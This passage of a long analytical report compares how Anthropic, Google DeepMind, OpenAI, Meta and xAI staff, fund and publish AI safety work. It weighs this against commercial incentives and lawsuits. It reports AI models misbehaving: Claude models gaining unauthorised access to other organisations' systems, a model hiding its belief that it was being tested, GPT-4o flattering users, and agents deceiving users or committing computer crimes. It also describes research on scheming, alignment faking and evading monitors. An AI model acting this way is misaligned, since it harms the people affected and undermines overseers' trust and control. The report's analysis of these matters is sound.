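At the pace of those five months, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers in 2026, Google DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12. Anthropic would publish about as many as in 2025, and the other two would publish more. OpenAI's output would rise by a third, in a year when the company expected to triple its spending on compute. That does not mean safety's share of OpenAI's resources fell, since there is no reason to expect the number of papers to grow in line with compute. The institute's staff took over the list from Stein-Perlman after July 2025, so different decisions about what to include could account for part of any recent change.

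Other counts differ. For 2025, Arb Research lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. Anthropic comes first in both counts, but Meta has six times as many outputs in one as in the other. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers papers accepted at three of the main machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The three developers with the most safety papers were Google DeepMind, whose researchers contributed to 107, OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Google DeepMind researchers led only 42 of their 107. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work on its own websites, so conference papers are a bad way to compare it with the others.

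OpenAI has also moved some of its published safety work from papers to system cards. Arb Research notes that these cards now run to about 60 pages and contain much of that work. The Future of Life Institute excludes such documents from its count, so OpenAI could be publishing more safety testing each year without the count rising. System cards describe specific models around the time of release, so they are more likely to cover product safety and catastrophic-risk evaluation than long-term alignment research.

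The subject matter has changed more clearly than the totals. In Delaney and colleagues' data, model organisms, control, honesty and power-seeking were the subjects of only seven of the 80 papers. By 2025 all three developers were publishing on how models might deceive people or escape supervision. According to Arb Research's lists, Anthropic studied why some models only pretend to be aligned and whether AI agents might act against the company using them. OpenAI tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. Google DeepMind studied whether models could evade monitors that read their reasoning.

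Delaney and colleagues expected some of this. They predicted more work on honesty and control, and on power-seeking if models began to show it. A commenter had asked why they were not more pessimistic about control, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little incentive to start. Arb Research now lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisations working on it. Their prediction that companies would neglect model organisms has been less accurate, at least for Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues had said might be an exception.

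This research may still have grown for commercial reasons. A company that sells AI agents needs them not to deceive or sabotage its customers, so work that once concerned hypothetical future systems now has an immediate use. A new paper on deception therefore does not necessarily show that a developer has become more willing to fund research with no commercial return.

Research in the wider field has grown much faster than the developers' output. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, and most of the growth came from researchers outside the established safety organisations and their funders. Interpretability was the largest subject over the whole period, with 28% of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 20%. Another 7% covered the Superalignment team's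 central problem, how to supervise systems whose work people struggle to check.

Some of the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified remain. Only 45 of the conference papers, or 2%, were mainly about multi-agent safety. Five were mainly about model organisms, although each paper could have only one label and another 34 were labeled as being about scheming and deception. If developers avoid multi-agent safety because they can't tell who would be blamed for a failure, selling more agents is unlikely to resolve that uncertainty, but it will probably make failures more common.

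## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI organise and staff safety work?

The Future of Life Institute's survey for the 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index asked each company to list its technical safety teams, say whether they worked on immediate product safety or more fundamental research, and give the number of full-time technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not classify them or give staff numbers. xAI did not return the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount, reporting at least ten people working on immediate product safety.

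### How many people work on safety?

Outsiders have therefore had to estimate. Olson (2026) did so in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

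Olson's counting method and definition of a safety job are not public, so the total could include both people who handle abuse reports and people who study deception in future models. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with one from Arb Research, which put safety staff in late 2025 at under 5% of employees at Anthropic, under 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. If 200 people were less than 3% of OpenAI's staff, the company would have had more than 6,600 employees, about 60% of the workforce of all four companies. It is more likely that the two sources counted different jobs.

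Estimates for the whole field also depend heavily on what counts as safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, twice as many as in 2022. Arb Research's figure for post-training work alone was more than 500. Only the ranking of the developers seems reasonably reliable, with Anthropic first and xAI last.

The table groups the main teams by the kind of work they do. This grouping is approximate because several teams do more than one kind.

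| Developer | Product safety | Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Long-term alignment research | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards; Trust and Safety | Frontier Red Team | Interpretability; Scalable Alignment; Control; Alignment Stress-Testing | No company figure |
| Google DeepMind | Mitigations | Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Amplified oversight; interpretability; automated alignment research; Loss of Control | No company figure |
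| Meta | AI Security | Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment (one team) | The same team; an alignment group in its FAIR research lab | No company figure |
| xAI | Applied Safety | Model Evaluation | No team named | Two or three, as reported in March 2026 |

*Teams from Arb Research's late 2025 list and, for Meta, its 2026 survey response.*

Reporting lines are also unclear. Arb Research names the leads of most of Anthropic's teams, including Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, who runs Scalable Alignment, but does not name the executives who set the teams' budgets.

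### Anthropic's teams

Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic and seven at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's descriptions of its teams show that product safety and long-term research can overlap within a team, so even a complete headcount by team would leave the split between the two uncertain. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that looks for ways to keep future models honest and harmless, and that also trains today's Claude and designs its persona. Societal Impacts studies how AI affects people and uses what it learns to improve products (Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*). The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, particularly in cybersecurity and national security, and develops defences (Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*).

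Anthropic's stated reason for building frontier models makes the split even less clear. The company argues that powerful AI will probably be built whatever it does, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also says that much safety research needs access to the most capable models. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company still makes this case in its August 2026 risk report, which has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company. If one accepts the argument, almost any training run contributes indirectly to safety. That is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the resources it puts into safety research itself, such as the 6% of R&D compute it reported for one week in July.

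### The February 2026 change to Anthropic's scaling policy

The same argument gives Anthropic a reason not to stop while its competitors continue. Its Responsible Scaling Policy bases the protections a model needs on the model's capabilities. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute called it a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urged the company to reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some developers now made a pause conditional on their competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

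A pledge to pause can affect how a company divides its resources, even if it never pauses. If the next model can't proceed until certain safety work is finished, even executives who care only about revenue have a reason to fund that work. A weaker pledge gives them less reason to keep that work on schedule. But a company that paused alone might lose its place at the frontier and gain little for safety. OpenAI's compute pledge also shows that a promise has little effect if the leadership considers it unrealistic.

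The policy also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 19 February 2026 the company committed to one such goal, developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) in the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic pays to find such flaws through its bug bounty. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

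Anthropic met that demanding goal early, though it concerned safeguards against misuse rather than long-term alignment. Unlike the old pledge to pause if safety work fell short, a roadmap goal commits the company to do certain work, and the company can change the goal as long as it records the change.

### Why are interpretability researchers working on shorter timescales?

Interpretability was one of the clearest examples of long-term research at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from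 their training.

One reason Lindsey gives is that models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning, the problem Pachocki described at OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

Another reason is that Claude has already misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Such a search can establish what a model did, but to explain why, investigators need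 to know what it believed at the time, including whether it still thought it was in a simulation.

The third reason is scientific. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better than that. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do the translation:

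1. One copy of the model receives a snapshot of the internal activity, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry real information.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a plausible description could still be wrong. Lindsey's team has built production monitors on similar tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

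This work also has a commercial case. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that businesses don't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could open those markets. Monitors also protect a paid product. And a company whose models have broken into other people's systems needs to be able to explain what happened.

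Still, commerce is probably not the main explanation, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier for a scientific reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues said they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well, and to check their progress with experiments. Earlier that year, the team had published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into understandable parts, and had made research on them a lower priority.

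The two decisions are connected. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after his team's post came out, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested had influenced him. Both companies also face much the same competition. But the reasons they gave are specific and can be checked, and mostly concern urgency and what had worked in the laboratory. Commercial value probably made the change easier to approve.

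Whether this counts as a move away from long-term research depends on how soon one expects much more capable systems. Arb Research reports that Anthropic's leaders expect AI to be able to do all of AI R&D by mid-2027. Eighteen months after December 2026 is mid-2028, a year later than that, so on the company's forecast an 18-month project can easily be about systems more capable than today's. If the forecast is much too early, Anthropic has given up some slower research that it would have had time to finish.

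### Does more safety work mean less risk?

A developer can put a lot of effort into safety without getting much safety in return. The best outside evidence on this is about Anthropic, which published a long risk assessment in August 2026 and let METR review it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three main kinds of argument for thinking that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

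- The models are unlikely to be capable of much harmful activity without being noticed.
- They are very unlikely to have severe bad goals that Anthropic does not know about and that influence everything they do.
- If something did go wrong, monitoring and other protections would probably limit the harm.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring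 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the low risk is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's safety work is effective. Limited capabilities would have kept the risk down even if the company had employed no alignment researchers, and Anthropic is working hard to remove those limits. For the same reason, a rise in risk next year would not show that Anthropic had cut its safety budget. Safety staff can strengthen only the other two arguments, which METR found less convincing.

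A comparison with the previous year weakly supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not completely negligible". METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team both endorsed that level. By August 2026, Anthropic was calling the risk low. Dropping "very" is a small change, but it is what one would expect if capabilities had grown faster than confidence in the protections.

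Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more non-public data for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

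The risk report describes some lapses that would not show up in headcounts. Mowshowitz lists among its topics grading that put pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach them to hide bad intentions, and an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

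### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's teams fit the categories more neatly than Anthropic's do. The Mitigations team handles banned accounts and jailbreaks, and trains models to refuse harmful requests. Frontier Safety Risk Assessment runs evaluations and maintains the company's safety framework. The amplified oversight team studies how people can use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which the Superalignment team also studied. Another group works on automating alignment research.

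Google DeepMind's alignment researchers set out their agenda in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whereas Arb Research, in its review that year, found no public alignment agenda from OpenAI. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a headcount for any of its safety teams, and its accounts give little indication of their size. Arb Research cites spending of £1.3 billion for the whole of Google DeepMind in 2024, but that excludes most of the real cost, including the compute for Gemini, Google's main AI model.

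Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented the framework, while OpenAI said its own was still in progress. The institute's reviewers nevertheless gave OpenAI a higher grade for safety frameworks, a C+ to Google DeepMind's C. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

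### Meta and xAI

In November 2023, six months before OpenAI dispersed one of its safety teams, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. The team had worked on problems such as bias, so closing it reorganised product safety and ethics work and did not cut long-term alignment research. The closure is evidence that commercial pressure does not always favour safety work on current products.

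Arb Research describes safety at Meta as "integrated into" capabilities research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most advanced models. In its 2026 survey response, Meta named a single team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses) and alignment. This team therefore covers catastrophic-risk evaluation and alignment research, and possibly product safety, but nobody outside Meta can tell how its members divide their time. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. These practices make staff less likely to say publicly if safety work is short of resources.

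xAI's two teams, Applied Safety and Model Evaluation, nominally focus on misuse. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no sign that xAI was working on the risks from much more capable systems. It also found no procedure linking the danger thresholds in xAI's framework to decisions about releasing a model. If the company really has two or three safety staff, it can hardly have divided them between product safety and long-term research in any meaningful way, and one resignation would remove a third or more of the team.

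xAI is also missing from one of the main outside assessments. In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside developers, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants.

### How do the developers compare in the AI Safety Index?

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the latest edition, the institute collected public evidence and survey responses up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area against absolute standards, so every company could fail. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The published grades are the averages of the experts' scores.

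| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the winter 2025 survey | Answered the summer 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | No | Yes |
| xAI | F | F | F | Yes | No |

Two of these areas roughly match the division between product safety and long-term research. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and incidents. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling much more capable systems, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Every developer in the table did worse on existential safety than on current harms, except xAI, which failed both.

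The gap does not measure spending. The reviewers judged existential safety against the size of an unsolved problem, and they called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". A company could therefore spend most of its safety budget on long-term alignment and still get a D. Comparing companies with each other is more useful because they all faced the same standard, but even then the grades partly measure openness. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the first edition for which it returned the survey. xAI answered one survey, according to the Future of Life Institute, and fell from fourth to seventh place when it did not answer the next. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and it also gives reviewers evidence for others.

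Arb Research's average of three outside ratings ranks the companies in a similar order, with Anthropic at 51%, OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 27%, and Meta and xAI at 17% each. One of the three ratings is an earlier edition of the same index, so the average is only partly independent of it.

### Is OpenAI typical?

OpenAI is in the middle on the rough measures available. Safety staff made up about the same small share of employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the two companies got the same overall grade. The four largest Western developers apart from xAI, including OpenAI, all backed away from pausing unilaterally. Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved towards research with nearer-term uses. Both redirected their interpretability teams, without any public dispute over resources.

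OpenAI is unusual in having promised a long-term alignment team a specific amount of compute and then closed the team within a year. Other developers made no such promise, so they could have kept their alignment researchers just as short of compute without outsiders noticing.

Ownership does not predict the differences very well. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division both belong to large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising, yet Google DeepMind has far more identifiable long-term research. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but Anthropic scores as high as or higher than OpenAI in five of the index's six areas.

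Founding purpose explains the rankings better. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all worried about advanced AI from the start, and those three companies lead every ranking here. However, a worried leader does not guarantee a larger safety effort. Arb Research reports that xAI's leadership puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Meta's at about zero, but xAI has the smaller safety effort. The founders' concerns may matter mostly because of the people they attract. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went to Anthropic after OpenAI, and a company that already has many safety researchers can hire more of them more easily.

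## Do commercial incentives favour the safety that users can see?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved some of their research towards nearer-term uses. Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation. On this account, a company that needs customers will fund the safety they notice, and long-term alignment research will get what is left. This explanation rests on several assumptions, however, and others fit some of the same evidence.

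### The argument step by step

1. Buyers reward a developer for qualities they can observe.
2. Buyers can observe whether a chatbot is rude or unreliable. They can't observe whether research on controlling future systems is succeeding.
3. Rivals and the public get much of the benefit of that research without paying for it.
4. Chips, skilled staff and leaders' attention are limited, so more of them for one kind of safety means less for the other.

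If all this is true, a developer that follows its commercial interests will spend less on long-term alignment than society would want.

The claim about observation is hard to dispute. Even METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment at Anthropic, so a customer comparing two chatbots has little chance of doing so. However, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out, safety research can also impress regulators and potential staff, who may pay closer attention to it than customers do.

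Developers have less incentive to fund alignment research mainly because the benefits are spread across society, and less because they take a long time to arrive. Companies often invest for years in a factory or a drug because they will own the result. Suppose a $100 million alignment project would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, 5% of which would have fallen on the developer. The developer would spend $100 million to save itself $50 million, although society would gain ten times what the project cost. A developer could keep its methods secret to gain an advantage, but then its rivals' systems would be no safer.

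The claim about limited resources is the least certain. A developer that could buy all the chips it wanted would not have to choose.

### What happens when only one task pays

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a standard economic model of this problem, in which an employer's worker divides effort between several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Such a bonus makes teachers put more effort into basic skills, some of it taken from the rest of their teaching.

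The model gives the best bonus for the measured task when the employer cannot measure the other one at all:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. $C_{12}$ is how much harder each task gets when the teacher does more of the other, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The denominator lowers the bonus if test scores are noisy ($\sigma_1^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk ($r$).

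Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so that the denominator equals 1. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, the best bonus is half of what the improvement in basic skills is worth. The school should pay less than the full value because a larger bonus would draw the teacher's effort away from teaching that the test doesn't measure. If the tasks did not compete for effort, $C_{12}$ would be zero and the school should pay the full value.

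Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed wage with no bonus. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. If the builder can switch effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed will lead them to take no care, so a fixed wage is best. This result depends on the assumption that people enjoy work up to a point and so will do some without a bonus.

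There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, when they found it hard to measure each person's sales.

An AI developer is like the teacher, with customers and investors paying the bonus. A school that sees a bonus doing damage can reduce it, but no one sets the market's reward for a pleasant chatbot, so no one can reduce that reward to protect alignment research.

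Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For a developer, this supports having a separate alignment team that nobody judges by product metrics. But a separate team protects only its researchers' time, because the developer still has to divide chips between teams, as the Superalignment team found.

### Dividing 100 units

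A simple calculation shows how far commercial incentives might shift the split. Suppose that a developer has 100 units of resources to divide between visible safety, *v*, and alignment research, *a*, and that its commercial benefit is

$$3\sqrt{v} + 1\sqrt{a}$$

The square roots give each kind of work diminishing returns, so four times the resources bring only twice the benefit. The weights of 3 and 1 mean that the same amount of work is worth three times as much to the company if customers can see it.

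The developer does best when the last unit spent on each kind of work brings the same benefit, which means $3/(2\sqrt{v}) = 1/(2\sqrt{a})$. Then $\sqrt{v} = 3\sqrt{a}$, so *v* is nine times *a*, and the split is 90 to 10.

| Situation | Weight on visible safety | Weight on alignment | Visible safety | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial benefit only | 3 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Alignment research also improves products | 3 | 1.5 | 80 | 20 |
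| Lawsuits make visible failures costlier | 4 | 1 | 94 | 6 |
| Society values both equally | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The weights are invented, and the size of the effect depends on the formula. With logarithms instead of square roots, the first split would be 75 and 25, but the direction of the effect would be the same.

If co-benefits raise the weight on alignment from 1 to 1.5, alignment gets twice the resources. In practice, though, the extra ten units would go to alignment projects that also improve products, as RLHF did, and research without such uses might gain nothing.

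How much society loses depends on whether product safety can make up for missing alignment research. If society's benefit is $\sqrt{v} + \sqrt{a}$, the 90/10 split is only about 11% worse than an equal one. If each kind of work is of little use without the other, so that the benefit is $\sqrt{v \times a}$, the 90/10 split is 40% worse, giving 30 instead of 50. People who think that careful work on each new model will eventually let developers control much more capable ones should find the commercial split less alarming than people who think that controlling those models is a different problem.

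The result also depends on the total being fixed. If the developer could buy unlimited resources at a constant price, it would buy each kind of safety until the last unit only just paid for itself. Lawsuits would then raise visible safety from 90 units to 160 and leave alignment at 10. Chips are scarce, so real developers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A growing company can also spend more on alignment every year without changing its priorities. With 1,000 units, the developer in the first row would give alignment 100, which is still a tenth.

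### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI quickly corrected a mistake that users could see. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the company had a lot to lose by waiting.

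The correction fits the commercial argument, but it also required few resources because OpenAI had a working version to go back to. Its quick response in April 2025 therefore doesn't show that it would spend heavily on a visible problem that took years of research to fix.

OpenAI's decisions before the launch are more revealing. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update.

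OpenAI had a metric for what users liked but none for whether the model was good for them, a problem very similar to that of paying teachers for test scores. It already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process.

The episode also complicates the idea that companies favour safety that users can see. Users could see every flattering answer, and many apparently enjoyed them, so the market rewarded the flaw until it became obvious across many conversations. Commercial incentives favour whatever pleases customers at the time, which only partly overlaps with product safety.

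Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the user data looked good. Sycophancy had been mostly a topic of alignment research, but it became part of product safety within days of the public failure.

### Do lawsuits push developers towards product safety?

Customers can leave a developer whose product harms them, and they or their families can sue. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes how Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The two sides settled, but many similar suits followed. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites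 from liability for what their users post.

Still, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to a review of court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). So far the pressure has come from legal costs, settlements, bad publicity and fear of losing a future case. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and partly blamed legal difficulties. But it had also struggled to earn revenue, and its founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in 2024, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence of what lawsuits alone can do.

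OpenAI faces a larger threat. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making unsupported claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. The states are following an approach that has already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

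OpenAI replied by listing its protections for young users, such as parental controls and break reminders. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, in August. By then Florida had sued and families had brought many private cases, so lawsuits probably influenced the launch, though the timing doesn't prove it.

The threat of lawsuits mostly pushes developers towards product safety, because a court needs someone who has already suffered harm, and nobody can sue over a system that does not exist yet. The damages after a catastrophe might also be far more than any company could pay, so this threat gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

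However, liability claims are beginning to cover alignment too. The October complaints also cover AI agents that deceive their users or commit computer crimes. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If courts accept such claims, the weight on alignment in the worked example would also rise, at least for research that prevents accidents with current agents.

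The states also cite OpenAI's unmet compute pledge as part of what they call a façade of safety. If the offence is claiming more safety than a company delivers, other developers may try to avoid trouble by claiming less rather than delivering more, because claiming less costs less.

### Visible safety is not secure either

Cuts to content moderation on social media suggest that companies do not reliably protect safety work, even when users can see it. In July 2026 TikTok cut trust and safety jobs for the second year running, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Meta, which runs social networks and trains AI models, wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).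 *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* passage describing "skeleton teams" at Meta, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

Having fewer moderators does not necessarily make moderation worse. Meta said in a statement reproduced by Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people did and found 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble getting bad decisions reversed. Both accounts could be right, because average performance can improve while the handling of unusual cases gets worse. Average performance is also much easier to measure.

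These cuts suggest that visibility to users is not enough to protect safety work. Most people use social networks for free, and the paying customers are advertisers. A user who sees an abusive post may complain but keep scrolling, so the company loses no money. Subscribers and businesses that pay for a chatbot have more power, so AI developers may protect product safety better than social networks do. But they will have the same reason to cut its cost, and outsiders will find it just as hard to tell whether a cut has made the work more efficient or worse.

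### Other explanations for the split

Developers may spend little on long-term alignment because they have too few people or good ideas to spend more on. In the worked example, a developer with only eight units of worthwhile alignment projects would spend eight, whatever weight it gave them. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, which is consistent with this explanation. But it poorly explains what happened at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team wanted more chips than it got.

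A shortage of people is more plausible, since technical AI safety is still a small field. But commercial incentives may partly cause that shortage. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, a forum post about researchers' incentives, suggests that people with a normal amount of altruism may prefer to work on capabilities. If developers offer more money and prestige for capability research, they will find fewer people to hire for alignment. They also employ many skilled engineers whom they could move to alignment work.

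**Leaders may doubt that the research is worth much.** Someone who thinks that dangerous systems are decades away, or that nobody can usefully study them yet, would fund little long-term alignment research even without commercial incentives. Sincere doubts about more theoretical work are compatible with Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike, which emphasises rigorous testing and feedback from real models, and with Pachocki's view that alignment progresses along with AI in general.

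Multi-agent safety is a rare topic even at the main machine learning conferences, where Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together contributed to at most a tenth of the safety papers. University researchers do not have to sell chatbots, so commercial pressure on developers can't fully explain this neglect. But a lack of concern among xAI's leaders does not explain why the company does so little, since they reportedly consider a catastrophe a serious possibility.

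A person's doubts about the value of alignment research are also hard to separate from their commercial interests. An executive who has to choose between a product launch and an alignment experiment has a reason to find the experiment unconvincing.

**Staff may want to do alignment research for its own sake.** This helps explain why companies do research that brings in no revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus, and many alignment researchers plainly care about their subject. A developer that wants to hire them has to let them work on it. Leike's description of Superalignment as a retention tool fits this well, as does the large amount of interpretability research at Anthropic.

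This kind of funding depends on how badly a company needs those researchers. It may also go to salaries more readily than to compute, since a company can keep a researcher for a while without granting every request for it. If a company promotes researchers mainly for improving the next model, even those who joined to work on alignment may drift away from it.

Finally, **alignment failures may already be hurting sales**. If so, developers will spend more on alignment than the commercial argument implies. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had not monitored all the training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

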